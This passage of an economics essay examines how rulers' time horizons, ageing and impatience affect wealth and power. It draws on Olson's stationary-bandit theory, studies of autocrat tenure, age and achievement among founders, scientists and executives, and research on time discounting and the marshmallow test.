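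A ruler can show this restraint out of self-interest, without any kindness. Olson's settled bandit chooses whatever tax rate brings in the most money, which may be very high, and treats his subjects as a rancher treats cattle. He is restrained only in that he stops where further theft would make him poorer.

Even that much restraint depends on how long the autocrat expects to rule. According to Olson, he gains by seizing any asset that is worth more today than the tax it will yield during his remaining time in power. A mill worth 1,000 that yields 80 a year in tax will bring in 2,400 over thirty years but only 400 over five, so a ruler who expects to fall within five years would gain more by seizing it. With no future to consider, he becomes a roving bandit again, and would also gain by refusing to repay his debts and by printing money.

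The same logic applies to ordinary taxes. Dourado's *An Olsonian puzzle* spells out the implication that secure autocrats should set lower rates than those who fear a coup. In a hypothetical country, output is 100 in a ruler's first year. It then grows by 3% a year if the tax is 20%, shrinks by 5% a year if the tax is 50%, because people invest too little, and halves every year if the tax is 90%. The ruler's total revenue would be as follows.

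| Expected time in power | Tax of 20% | Tax of 50% | Tax of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| 5 years | 106 | 226 | 174 |
| 30 years | 952 | 785 | 180 |

The best of the three rates falls from 90% to 50% and then to 20% as the ruler's expected tenure grows. The lowest rate becomes the best only when expected tenure exceeds about 25 years, which is longer than most rulers can count on.

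These totals leave out impatience, which could lead even a ruler who never died or lost office to tax heavily. Suppose he valued each year's revenue 10% less than the previous year's (γ = 0.9). Revenue from the three rates would then be worth about 274, 345 and 164 to him, and he would choose 50%, like the ruler who expects to last five years.

### Rivals who expect to meet again

Long horizons could also restrain rivals of roughly equal strength. Two rulers who share a border might decide each year whether to raid each other. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both raid, each gets 1. If only one raids, the raider gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single year, each ruler does better by raiding, whatever the other does, but when both raid, both end up worse off than if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

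The calculation changes if the rulers face the same choice every year. Suppose each holds back until the other raids, and then raids every year from then on. Lasting peace is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − γ). A surprise raid brings 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Peace is worth at least as much as the raid when:

γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

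A bigger temptation requires more patience. If a successful raid brought 21 instead of 5, γ would have to be at least 0.9. Once the hazard rate h is included, γ(1 − h) must reach the threshold.

A threshold of 0.5 is very easy to meet when decisions are yearly. An American man of 80 with 3% impatience gives next year a weight of about 0.92, even after allowing for his risk of death. Mortality therefore gives even an old ruler little reason to attack a neighbor who can hit back next year. It matters much more when punishment is slow. For a man with a 2% annual risk of death and 3% impatience, the weight would fall below 0.5 if his rival took about 14 years to respond. For a perfectly patient man with the same risk of death, that would take about 34 years. Longer lives should therefore help most with agreements that someone could break in secret for decades.

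Patience makes cooperation possible in this game but does not guarantee it, because two very patient rulers who expect raids from each other will both keep raiding. The argument also assumes that the victim survives the first raid, can see who did it and is able to retaliate, and that neither ruler knows when the last round will be. An uncertain date of death therefore damages cooperation less than a fixed date of departure. If both rulers knew they would retire in ten years, neither would have a reason to hold back in the tenth year, so neither would have one in the ninth, and the same reasoning would rule out cooperation in every earlier year.

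Olson thought that this conditional cooperation explains how hunter-gatherer bands of only 50 to 100 people can keep order without a ruler. Each family can make clear that it will cooperate only if the others do. In a population of a million, one person's behavior has almost no effect on anybody else's. A typical person there gets about a millionth of the benefit of keeping order but bears the whole burden of any contribution, a problem that longer lives would not solve.

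### Evidence from rulers' time in power

Researchers cannot observe how long a dictator expects to last, so they need a substitute. In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, Clague, Keefer, Knack and Olson (1996) used the time an autocrat had already been in power. They justified this choice with records of coups from 1948 to 1982. In those records, the chance of a coup attempt was 32% in an autocrat's first year, 20% in the second and below 10% in most years after the sixth, so a long-serving autocrat could reasonably expect more time in power than a new one.

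They then compared tenure with six measures of how secure property and contracts were, using data from 1969 to 1990. These included ratings sold to foreign investors, the black-market price of foreign currency and the share of money kept in banks, which tends to be low where people do not trust contracts. All six were better under autocrats who had ruled longer, but only three of the relationships were statistically significant. When they compared different years within the same country, five were significant.

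The differences were modest. On a 50-point index of investor ratings, an autocrat with 25 years in power scored about 3.4 points higher than one in a similar country with two years in power. Within the same country, the estimated gain was 1.3 points.

Good policies might also keep rulers in power, in which case the researchers would have cause and effect backwards. Property rights were no more closely related to a ruler's tenure a year later than to tenure a year earlier, which does not support that explanation. The researchers also ran a more direct test, predicting each autocrat's tenure from his age on taking power and his predecessor's tenure, but these were poor predictors. Only two of the six results were significant, and one of them went against the theory.

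Clague and colleagues mainly measured safety from coups. They played down natural death because even an 80-year-old American man has more than five years left on average, and because autocrats can do much more to prevent a coup than to prevent death from old age. On five of the six measures, property rights within a country also improved more with the time a ruling party or family had held power than with the individual leader's tenure. So a group can have a long horizon even though its members are mortal, and the study is weak evidence about the effects of longer lives.

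Jong-A-Pin and Mierau's *No Country for Old Men* (2022) came closer to that question. It modeled a dictator who spreads a country's resources over his reign, and predicted that growth would fall as his risk of death or overthrow rose. Data on dictators in 116 countries fit the model, even with fixed differences between dictators taken into account. But old rulers also have less energy, which might slow growth even if they cared about the future as much as ever.

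Very long reigns seem to go badly for other reasons too. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009 and found that growth fell, inflation rose and democratic institutions weakened the longer a ruler stayed in power. They explain this partly with Olson's argument that a ruler near the end of his rule has less future to protect. They also suggest that dictators gradually lose touch with reality because advisers are afraid to bring bad news, and a longer life would make that worse.

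These results and those of Clague and colleagues could both be right, although they seem to conflict. A new ruler's horizon may lengthen as the danger of a coup falls, then shorten again as old age approaches. Clague and colleagues used the logarithm of tenure, which gives much more weight to an autocrat's first few years in power than to an increase from ten years to thirteen, so their method would mostly pick up the early improvement.

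Foreign aid offers another test, because a ruler can either invest the money or use it to protect himself. Wright (2008), in *To Invest or Insure?*, argued that insecure dictators spend aid on repression, buying off opponents and private savings in case they lose power. In data on dictatorships in 71 developing countries from 1961 to 2001, aid was associated with higher growth when dictators had long horizons and with lower growth when they had short ones.

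Kilby and Kline (2012) reran the analysis and found that the positive half of that finding depended on two unusual observations for Jordan. Without them, aid had no effect on growth under dictators with long horizons, but it was still associated with lower growth under those with short ones. This fits a weaker version of Olson's theory, in which insecurity makes rulers waste money but security does not make them invest it well. Insecure rulers can also be easier to influence. LSE's *Foreign aid encourages trade liberalization when given to politically insecure leaders* (2015) reports that they are more willing to open their markets in return for aid, which they need to stay in power.

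### Patient rulers with other aims

Olson's theory assumes that a ruler wants revenue, but Stalin and Mao let millions of people starve when they could have taxed them. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen cites both as stationary bandits who did not act like profit-maximizers. Olson himself wrote that autocrats harm their subjects most through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, and a longer horizon gives a ruler more time to pursue those as well.

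Even a ruler who wants a rich country may not want the institutions that would make it rich. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) describes the economist James Robinson's 1998 objection that secure property and the rule of law tend to undermine a dictator's hold on power. That seems right for many dictatorships, but it doesn't explain why some autocrats protected property and saw their countries grow quickly.

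Millemaci and colleagues also built a measure of how well governments serve their citizens' long-term welfare, based partly on the priority they give to health and education. Across more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019, democracies scored higher in every decade, by at least 0.85 standard deviations. The researchers think fast growth under some autocrats probably came from the regime's self-interest, as Olson would have expected, but this growth did not usually bring wider benefits of this kind.

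### When one move can remove a rival

The most serious objection to the repeated-game argument is that some attacks leave nobody to retaliate. Suppose a ruler can launch one attack with a chance p of permanently eliminating a neighbor. If it succeeds, the attacker gets 5 every year, and if it fails, both sides raid each other forever and get 1. The attack yields an average of 5p + (1 − p) a year, while peace yields 3, so attacking is better whenever p is above one half. This threshold doesn't depend on the discount factor, so patient and impatient rulers would attack at the same odds. Each side also has to fear that the other will strike first. In some models, a longer future even makes conflict more likely.

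Olson's history of democracy fits this objection well. He argued that rival leaders share power when none can defeat the others or carve out a separate territory to rule alone. England's seventeenth-century civil wars produced no lasting winner, and by 1689 the main groups preferred a parliament that included them all to more fighting. Olson's theory predicts that if one group had been strong enough to crush the rest, the result would have been another autocracy, however long the group's leaders expected to live.

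Olson was also pessimistic about autocracies with patient rulers, because of succession. An absolute ruler cannot allow an independent body to choose the next one, since a body with that much power could also remove him. His subjects therefore never know who will follow, and no court can hold him or his successor to a promise, so they invest less even if the present ruler means well. An heir can lengthen the ruler's horizon and reduce the uncertainty, but Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had consistently respected property. *No Better Time Than Now* offers a partial exception, a model in which doubt about the next dictator can encourage wealthy people to invest under the present one.

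Not aging would delay an autocrat's succession, but a coup could still force it at any time, and his promises would be no easier to enforce. Olson thought property was safest in lasting democracies, although their leaders' horizons may be shorter than a typical autocrat's. Clague and colleagues found some support for this. Within democracies, a leader's time in office significantly affected only one of their six measures, presumably because courts and elections restrained leaders who would soon leave office.

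## How achievement and risk-taking change with age

Aging could stop people from gaining wealth and power long before they die. If most people lose the ability or will to build anything new by sixty, living to two hundred would add little to their wealth or power unless the extra years were vigorous. Career records of founders, scientists and executives offer evidence of how much people decline, but four different causes can produce similar records.

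Older people may achieve less because they lose ability, so each attempt goes worse than it would have earlier. They may be as able as ever but make fewer attempts, perhaps because they are already comfortable or spend their time on administration. They may also have less to gain from an attempt whose rewards come only after they retire. Survivorship can bias estimates of how achievement changes with age in either direction, because the people still working at seventy are not a random sample of those who started at twenty-five.

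| Cause | Pattern to expect | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | The same person's attempts gradually get worse | Results per attempt for the same people over time |
| Fewer attempts | Attempts become rarer but stay as good | Number of attempts compared with results per attempt |
| Less to gain near the end | Behavior changes with the retirement date or the reward | A jump at the usual retirement age |
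| Survivorship | People who stay differ from people who leave | Records that include those who left |

A longer life would not equally affect all the reasons people achieve less as they age. Medicine that kept people young would prevent the loss of ability, and a career with no end date would preserve the reward for attempting something late in life, but neither would make comfortable people try harder.

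### Founders

*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined American administrative data on firms, workers and owners to find out how old successful founders are. According to NBER's *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything* (2018), the data covered 2.7 million founders whose companies went on to hire at least one employee. These founders were 42 on average when they started their companies, while those behind the fastest-growing 1 in 1,000 companies were 45 on average.

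An average age depends on how many people start companies at each age as well as how often they succeed, so it doesn't measure the success rate alone. The table shows one million hypothetical founders, with numbers chosen to match both averages.

| Age at founding | Founders | Top companies | Top companies per 1,000 founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 150,000 | 75 | 0.5 |
| 35 | 300,000 | 270 | 0.9 |
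| 45 | 300,000 | 330 | 1.1 |
| 55 | 180,000 | 234 | 1.3 |
| 65 | 70,000 | 91 | 1.3 |

In this example, a 55-year-old founder is 2.6 times as likely to succeed as a 25-year-old. People aged 35 still start more of the top companies than people aged 55, because more of them start companies. Other success rates would also fit the two averages, so the averages alone cannot show the age at which the rate stops rising. But older founders must succeed more often on average, because the successful founders are on average three years older than the rest.

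Part of the reason may be that someone who gives up a good salary at fifty to start a company probably has a better idea than a student with little to lose, so a particular student would not necessarily do better by waiting. Experience also seems to help. NBER reports that founders with at least three years in the same broad industry as their company reached the top group at twice the rate of founders with none. In MIT News' *A business edge that comes with age*, Azoulay said there is no such thing as a 25-year-old biotech entrepreneur, because reaching the frontier of that field takes a doctorate and several research posts.

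Azoulay also described an objection from venture capitalists, who say they are looking for the one company in a million, not the one in a thousand. Apple, Microsoft and Google all had young founders. Azoulay replied that everyone knew young founders could build such companies, and that the study was about how likely this is. That answer is good for most purposes, but the largest fortunes come from these rare companies, which are too few to give a reliable age profile. The average founder in computing and wireless telecoms was still about 40.

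If older founders succeed mainly because of experience, a short life limits them mostly because learning takes up so much of it. A founder who spends twenty years learning an industry and starts a company at 45 may have only another twenty or twenty-five years to use that knowledge.

### Great discoveries

Scientists, by contrast, are reputed to do their best work when young. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, checked this by working out how old 525 Nobel laureates were when they did their prize-winning work. The average ages were as follows.

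| Field | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 |

The reputation fits one period of physics well. The share of physics laureates who did their prize-winning work by 40 peaked at 78% in 1934, soon after the development of quantum mechanics, and fell to 19% by 2000. Werner Heisenberg, who developed one version of the theory at 23, had nearly failed his doctoral exams two years earlier because he knew so little classical electromagnetism. This gap seems to have done him little harm, because the new physics had made much of the old training less important.

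Bodily aging cannot easily explain why the peak age of discovery first fell and then rose by more than a decade within a century. Jones and Weinberg found that theorists made their discoveries about 4.4 years earlier than empirical scientists, and that laureates who finished their training later also made their discoveries later. They do not claim to have identified the causes, but the pattern suggests that how much newcomers have to learn strongly affects the age at which they make discoveries.

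Nobel Prizes are an imperfect record of late achievement. They go to living people, often decades after the work, so someone who makes a discovery at 75 may not live to receive one. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that laureates' prize-winning papers were not randomly timed within their careers, while their other important papers were equally likely to come at any point.

### Fewer papers or weaker ones

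The same random pattern holds for less famous scientists. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least twenty years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. One of the paper's examples is the chemist John Fenn, who did his Nobel-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire.

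Most of the physicists nevertheless published their most-cited paper during their first twenty years. To find out why, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers but kept the publication dates. The shuffled careers showed the same drop after twenty years, so the drop came from the number of papers published at each stage, and partly from including careers that lasted little more than twenty years. A physicist who writes 40 papers in the first half of her career and 10 in the second has an 80% chance of writing her best one in the first half, even if the later papers are just as good on average.

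Their model separates ability from luck with a simple equation:

c = Q × p

Here c is the number of citations a paper receives, p is the potential of the project, which is largely luck, and Q is the scientist's ability to make something of it. Sinatra and colleagues compared Q between the first and second halves of 823 long careers. In 95% of cases, the difference was no larger than chance would produce. But they tested each person separately, so noise could hide a modest decline shared by everyone. The physicists were also survivors, as the researchers acknowledge, because the sample excluded anyone who went more than five years without a paper. That would remove many people whose work had faded.

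Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, examined 5.6 million biomedical articles from 1980 to 2009. Once they accounted for survivorship by comparing scientists with their own earlier work, they found that average citations per article fell steadily throughout a career. Between the youngest and oldest scientists, the drop equaled 65% of the average for first authors, who usually carry out the research, and 48% for last authors, who usually run the laboratory.

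A simple average over all scientists hides this decline because the weaker ones tend to leave. Suppose half of young scientists average 40 citations per paper and the other half average 10, for an overall average of 25. Thirty years later, the weaker half have left and the others' average has fallen by a quarter, to 30. The overall average has risen from 25 to 30 although nobody improved. In the actual data, average citations rose and then fell with experience, but this pattern disappeared when Yu and colleagues compared each scientist with themselves at different stages of their career.

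The number of articles, by contrast, peaked after 21 to 25 years of experience, and the quality of a scientist's best work changed little over the career. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because Sinatra and colleagues mainly described a scientist's best paper and Yu and colleagues the average one. A senior scientist may produce many ordinary papers and still be as likely as ever to produce an outstanding one.

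The fall in average quality does not prove that scientists lose ability with age. Senior scientists put their names on the work of many students, which could lower their average, although Yu and colleagues found that the decline remained after adjusting for how many papers each person wrote. Older authors also used fewer new concepts and cited older research, perhaps from habit or lack of time.

In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), the timing of a scientist's most-cited paper was random in every group except university faculty on the path to tenure, a permanent post. The timing was still random among scientists in general who had similar publication records and starting dates, so the exception probably has more to do with the job's incentives than with age.

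*Academic vs. Biological Age in Research on Academic Careers* (2021) describes a Norwegian study in which output peaked at ages 45 to 49. But another study, based on surveys of Norwegian professors from 1982, 1992 and 2001, suggested that older people may publish less because their generation always published less. Among Spanish researchers, output fell with age only for the low performers, and it stayed level or rose in the middle and top groups. People therefore commonly make fewer attempts in later life, but this is far from universal, even among those whose bodies are aging normally.

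### New ideas and old habits

Citation counts may miss a different kind of decline, since a paper can be popular without changing anything. In May 2026, Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans published research in *Science* on 12.5 million scientists. According to Pittwire (2026), they found that scientists' work becomes less "disruptive" as their careers go on but more likely to link existing ideas in new ways. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the older work it was based on. The usual index is:

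D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, j is the number that cite both it and its references, and k is the number that cite only its references. If i is 60, j is 20 and k is 20, D is 0.4.

Survivorship might explain part of the decline. Park Jonghwa, a biomedical engineer quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, suggested that disruptive people may leave academia earlier. But early departures cannot explain all of it, because Cui and colleagues also found the decline among 64,385 scientists whose careers lasted at least forty years.

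More seriously, the index may not measure new ideas. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33 with only three later papers in the calculation. They also found that Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest in the study's own country data, with more than half of their papers scoring above zero, compared with 27% for China. They suggest that researchers in small or poorly funded systems may just cite differently, for example by replacing international references with local ones.

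They were equally unconvinced by a test based on retirement rules. In 1994, American universities lost the right to force professors to retire at 70, and Cui and colleagues argued that American scientists then began to cite older work than British scientists did. The difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years, which is weak evidence that keeping older professors slows science.

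Some decline still seems to appear when researchers use a different index. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also criticizes the disruption index, but it found that several alternative measures fall with academic age, though less strongly. These measures all still depend on citations. In *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers*, Li, Livan and Righi (2023) found that computer scientists and physicists published their most disruptive paper, but not their most-cited one, earlier than chance would predict. Fewer scientists peaked late, but those who did tended to reach higher peaks once the researchers adjusted for the general fall in disruption over time.

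These studies measure the years since a scientist's first paper, not bodily age. The difference matters because a scientist can become a beginner again by entering a new field. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) followed 87,419 scientists with careers of at least forty years and grouped them by how readily they moved into new fields. In every group, their work became less disruptive with experience. But the quarter who moved most were about as disruptive late in their careers as the quarter who moved least had been at the start. Those who moved most also published fewer papers, which may help explain why such scientists have become less common.

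Changing fields might keep scientists open to new ideas, or scientists who are already open to new ideas might be more likely to change fields. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, found a similar pattern in the work scientists cite. The average age of that work rises from about eight years to twelve over a forty-year career. It rises faster for scientists who have an early success and more slowly for those who change institutions, change topics or work with younger colleagues. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) found that teams with a higher share of first-time authors produce more disruptive papers.

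If attachment to old ideas comes from experience, curing bodily aging would not remove it. A scientist who stayed physically thirty for three centuries could still spend most of that time defending what she learned in the first ten years. In *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026), Evans says that intellectual aging is partly social, because people push well-known scholars to return to the work that made them famous.

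### Executives near retirement

Buying another company is one of the quickest ways for a chief executive to gain control of more people and money. In *The acquisitiveness of youth*, Yim (2013) found that American firms were about 30% less likely to announce an acquisition if their chief executive was 20 years older. If a firm led by a 45-year-old had a 10% chance of making an acquisition in a given year, a similar firm led by a 65-year-old would have about a 7% chance.

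Yim attributes the age effect to pay. An acquisition usually brings the chief executive a large, permanent pay rise, which is worth more to someone with many years left in the job. A rise of $1 million a year is worth $20 million in total to an executive who will stay for twenty years and $3 million to one who will retire in three. The age effect was strongest where executives could expect or influence such a rise. Declining ability or energy would not easily explain that difference.

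Several rival explanations fit less well. According to CFA Institute (2013), Yim found that neither falling overconfidence nor acquisitive firms' tendency to hire young executives explained the effect. IR Magazine reports that University of British Columbia researchers found male executives aged 45 or younger 4% more likely to pursue acquisitions and attributed this to testosterone. But they used age as a stand-in for testosterone, so their data cannot separate the effect of hormones from the effect of having a longer career ahead.

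Takeovers of an executive's own firm give a clearer test. The executive often loses the job, which costs a 55-year-old perhaps ten years of salary and a 65-year-old very little. Jenter and Lewellen (2011), in *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions*, found that among 5,537 American public companies from 1992 to 2008, the yearly chance of receiving a takeover bid was close to 4% while the chief executive was under 65 and about 6% after that. It jumped at 65, with no gradual rise beforehand.

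Ability does not drop suddenly at 65, so the jump at that age is good evidence that approaching retirement changes behavior. Buyers also paid smaller premiums for firms with executives over 65, which suggests these executives were more willing to accept an offer. A board without a good successor might also choose to sell at that point, which would produce a jump for a different reason, but the cause would still be the end of a career rather than a decline in the executive's abilities.

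Retirement incentives probably do not explain all of older executives' caution. Matthew Serfling's 2014 study found that American firms with older chief executives spent less on research and had less volatile share prices. *The Young and the Restless* (2016) found that younger executives in Britain made more acquisitions and spent more on large capital projects. Investors rated their acquisitions more highly, which suggests that younger executives are not merely reckless. This could be because judgment declines with age, or because the best opportunities go to firms that hire younger people.

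### Rulers

Older rulers do not seem to become more cautious in the same way. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam reported in 2005 that older leaders were generally more likely than younger ones to start and escalate military disputes.

Having little time left can discourage or encourage risk. A 68-year-old executive gains little from a merger that pays off over fifteen years, but a ruler of the same age who wants to recover a lost province may see his last chance. He also has fewer years in which to suffer retaliation, and in the repeated game between neighboring rulers, patience supported peace only because each had a future to protect.

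Survivorship makes it particularly hard to isolate the effect of age on rulers. The danger of a coup is greatest in an autocrat's first years, so old autocrats are disproportionately those who were skilled or ruthless enough to last. These same people might have started as many disputes at 45. Countries in dangerous regions may also prefer experienced leaders, in which case the disputes would partly explain the leaders' age.

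Following the same rulers over time would control for fixed differences between them, but it would not separate the effects of aging from those of growing experience and increasing power. Term limits could help separate the effects of aging from those of nearing the end of one's rule, because a healthy 50-year-old president and a frail 75-year-old one must leave after the same time in office. If both became more aggressive in their final year, the approaching end of their power would explain the change better than age would. This comparison works only where leaders obey term limits, so it excludes autocrats who hold power for life.

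## How impatient people are and whether it keeps them poorer

Impatience could limit what people accumulate at any age. Economists and psychologists usually measure it by asking people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Someone might choose between $10 today and $11 tomorrow, then between $10 today and $12 tomorrow, with the later sum rising until she prefers to wait. The offer at which she switches shows what return she requires for waiting. In *Measuring Time Preferences*, Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016) found that more than 60% of recent studies used such money choices.

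People often demand very high returns for waiting to receive money. Harrison, Lau and Williams put the average discount rate at 28% a year for a representative group of 268 Danes in 2002. Andersen and colleagues later estimated about 10% for a similar group, after allowing for the falling value of extra money. If a second $10 brings less pleasure than the first, a person may insist on $20 next year in place of $10 now, even if they value next year more than half as much as this year. Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, found average rates of 39% to 51% in another Danish group. At 45% a year, $100 due in ten years would be worth about $2.40 today. Someone who cared that little about the future would hardly ever save for old age, so these rates probably measure more than patience.

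People can seem impatient when choosing between larger sums too. When the American armed forces offered departing personnel either a lump sum or yearly payments, 90% of enlisted personnel and half of officers took the lump sum, which was usually worth $25,000 to $50,000. The yearly payments were the better deal for anyone with a discount rate below 17% to 20%, but they also came with a continuing tie to the reserves, which may have deterred some people.

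The risk of death at working ages is far too small to explain such rates, and reminding people of death does not seem to change their choices much. In *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, Tunney and Raybould (2022) asked 189 people to write about either their own death or a dental procedure, then choose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, although an earlier experiment had found that thoughts of death made people more patient. But a few minutes of writing is a weak test of how lifelong awareness of death affects people.

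### Saving next year

Most studies find that people demand a lower yearly return for long delays than for short ones, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. One researcher, McAlvanah, found an average yearly discount factor of 0.87 over the next six years but 0.94 between 12 and 18 years from now. Economists often describe this pattern with a simpler formula that David Laibson popularized in 1997. A reward today has a weight of 1, and a reward t years away has a weight of:

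w(t) = βγ^t

Here γ is the ordinary yearly discount factor, and β, a number between 0 and 1, further reduces the value of every delayed reward by the same proportion. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the formula with β = 0.7 and γ = 0.957. The first year of delay then removes about 33% of a reward's value, and each later year removes about 4% of what remains.

Suppose a 35-year-old woman with these values can spend $1,000 now or put it in a retirement account that grows by 5% a year until she is 65. She could also wait and make the deposit next year. If every dollar she spends is equally useful to her, at age 35 she would value the two deposits as follows.

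| | Deposit at 35 | Deposit at 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at 65 | $4,322 | $4,116 |
| Present value of that balance to her | $809 | $771 |
| Present value of the spending she gives up | $1,000 | $670 |

She spends the $1,000 now and sincerely plans to save next year. At 36 she faces the same kind of choice and puts off saving again, so she never makes a deposit. With the same γ but no penalty (β = 1), she would have saved $1,000 every year and retired with about $70,000.

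At 35 she would gladly sign a contract that forced her to start saving next year, and it would solve her problem, whereas a longer life would not. Some real savers seem to want such contracts. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin studied a savings account in the Philippines that restricted its owners' later choices. People whose short-term and long-term discount rates differed more were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use it, though the result was only marginally significant.

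A β of 0.7 may be too low. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger estimated 0.97 for choices about money and 0.90 for choices about when to do work. With a β of 0.90, the woman would save every year until she was 43, and with 0.97 until she was 58. Epper and colleagues found no bias towards the present on average. About a third of their participants were equally impatient about the near and distant future, slightly fewer were more impatient about the near future, and slightly more were less impatient about it.

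The evidence for hyperbolic curves is also mixed. In three experiments by the psychologist Daniel Read, people required a total return about 40% higher when he divided a period into shorter ones than when he asked about the whole period at once. No fixed discount curve can produce that result. Ericson, White and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, found that simple rules of thumb based on the absolute and percentage differences between two offers explained people's choices better than discounting did. Other researchers have since argued that the study's method unfairly favored the rules of thumb.

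### Impatience, cash shortage or distrust

In theory, a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later should show very little about patience. If a woman can borrow at 5% and an experimenter offers her 20% for waiting, she should wait, borrow whatever she wants to spend now and keep the difference. But many people seem to treat the offer separately from the rest of their finances. In one experiment, more than half of the participants who chose an immediate check over a larger one two weeks later waited more than two weeks to cash it.

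Some of the impatience comes from a shortage of cash. Krupka and Stephens followed 1,194 people between 1972 and 1974 and found that they required lower returns for waiting after their household finances improved. A person with an overdue bill may have good reason to take $20 today over $30 next month, even if she cares a great deal about her old age.

Others may doubt that the later payment will arrive. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* describes an experiment in which small children could earn a second marshmallow by not eating the first. They waited 734 seconds on average in the ordinary version. After failed commitments they waited 535 seconds if the outcome had been bad and 394 if it had been good, so they seem to have reacted to unreliability and not just to disappointment.

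Longer lives would not give people who are short of cash the money or credit they need, or give people who distrust a promise a reason to believe it.

### Patient people are somewhat richer

Even a flawed measure of patience could predict who becomes wealthy. Epper and colleagues invited 27,613 people who had lived in Copenhagen at the age of seven to take part in an online experiment, and 3,620, aged 37 on average, completed it. Each person divided ten blocks of points, worth real money, between a payment in 8 weeks and one in 16 weeks, with a return of 5% to 25% for waiting. The researchers then matched these choices to Danish administrative records of each person's finances, which banks and employers report directly.

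The most patient third of people ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third throughout 2001–2015. People with the highest patience score had an expected rank 11.4 percentiles above those with the lowest. With 70 controls, including education, income, school grades, parents' wealth and attitude to risk, the difference was still 8.5 percentiles. Some of these controls may hide part of the effect, because patient people also stay in education longer and earn more by age 40.

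Wealth might make people patient, rather than patience making them wealthy. To check, Epper and colleagues used a cruder measure of patience, based on survey answers that 2,548 older Danes had given when they were 18 to 21. Those answers still predicted their wealth about thirty years later. A temporary shortage of cash at the time of the experiment cannot explain this result, but family background could affect both patience and wealth.

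An advantage of 11 percentiles would move someone from the middle of the wealth distribution to the 61st percentile, far short of a great fortune. Patience alone accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's wealth ranks. People whose parents were in the richest third ranked about 15 percentiles higher than those whose parents were in the poorest third. People with the highest patience scores had on average 215,000 kroner (about $33,000) more wealth than those with the lowest. This gap was almost zero among the poorest tenth, who may have been unable to borrow any more however impatient they were, and about three times the average near the top of the wealth distribution.

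The pattern also appears outside Denmark. For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk, Becker and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that preferences, including patience, varied more within countries than between them. They also found that these preferences were linked to individual saving within countries and to average income across countries. The comparison across countries is harder to interpret, because saving makes more sense where banks are safe and courts enforce contracts. In their review, Cohen and colleagues conclude that measures of patience and self-control nearly always explain less than 5% of the differences in how people handle economic choices over time.

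### What the marshmallow test predicts

The best-known evidence that patience matters comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments at Stanford University's nursery school in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Children who waited longer for a second treat tended to score higher years later on the SAT, an American university entrance test. The correlations were large (0.57 for mathematics and 0.42 for verbal scores), but they came from only 35 children.

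Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, gave a similar test to 918 children and focused on the 552 whose mothers had no college degree. Among these, a child who waited one standard deviation longer scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on school achievement at 15. The difference fell to 0.08 with controls for family background, home environment and early ability, and to a statistically insignificant 0.05 with further controls for the child's skills and behavior at the time of the test. Most of the difference was between children who waited less than 20 seconds and those who waited longer. The test stopped after 7 minutes, so it could not measure differences in patience among the 45% of the 552 children who lasted that long.

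Benjamin, Laibson and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification*, surveyed 113 people in their late 40s who had been in Mischel's original studies as children. How long they had waited at nursery school had an average correlation of 0.02 with 11 outcomes that included net worth, income and savings. A broader index of self-control, which added ratings of their personality at 17, 27 and 37, had an average correlation of 0.19. The sample was small, and 97% had a four-year degree. Only 34 of them had taken the version of the test that had seemed to predict later success in earlier research. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a single test of patience in childhood predicts much about who will become rich.

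### The rich who keep saving

If people saved only to pay for their own future spending, they would build up wealth while working and run it down in old age. Not knowing when they will die gives them reason to hold some back, but that caution alone would not keep a billionaire from spending heavily. An 80-year-old with $1 billion earning 3.5% a year could spend about $70 million every year and not run out before 100.

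In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (1998), the economist Christopher Carroll argued that the saving of the richest American households cannot be explained if they want wealth only for later spending by themselves or their heirs. He proposed that they value wealth for itself, or for benefits such as power and status that it brings while they keep it. He called this the "capitalist spirit" model, after the sociologist Max Weber.

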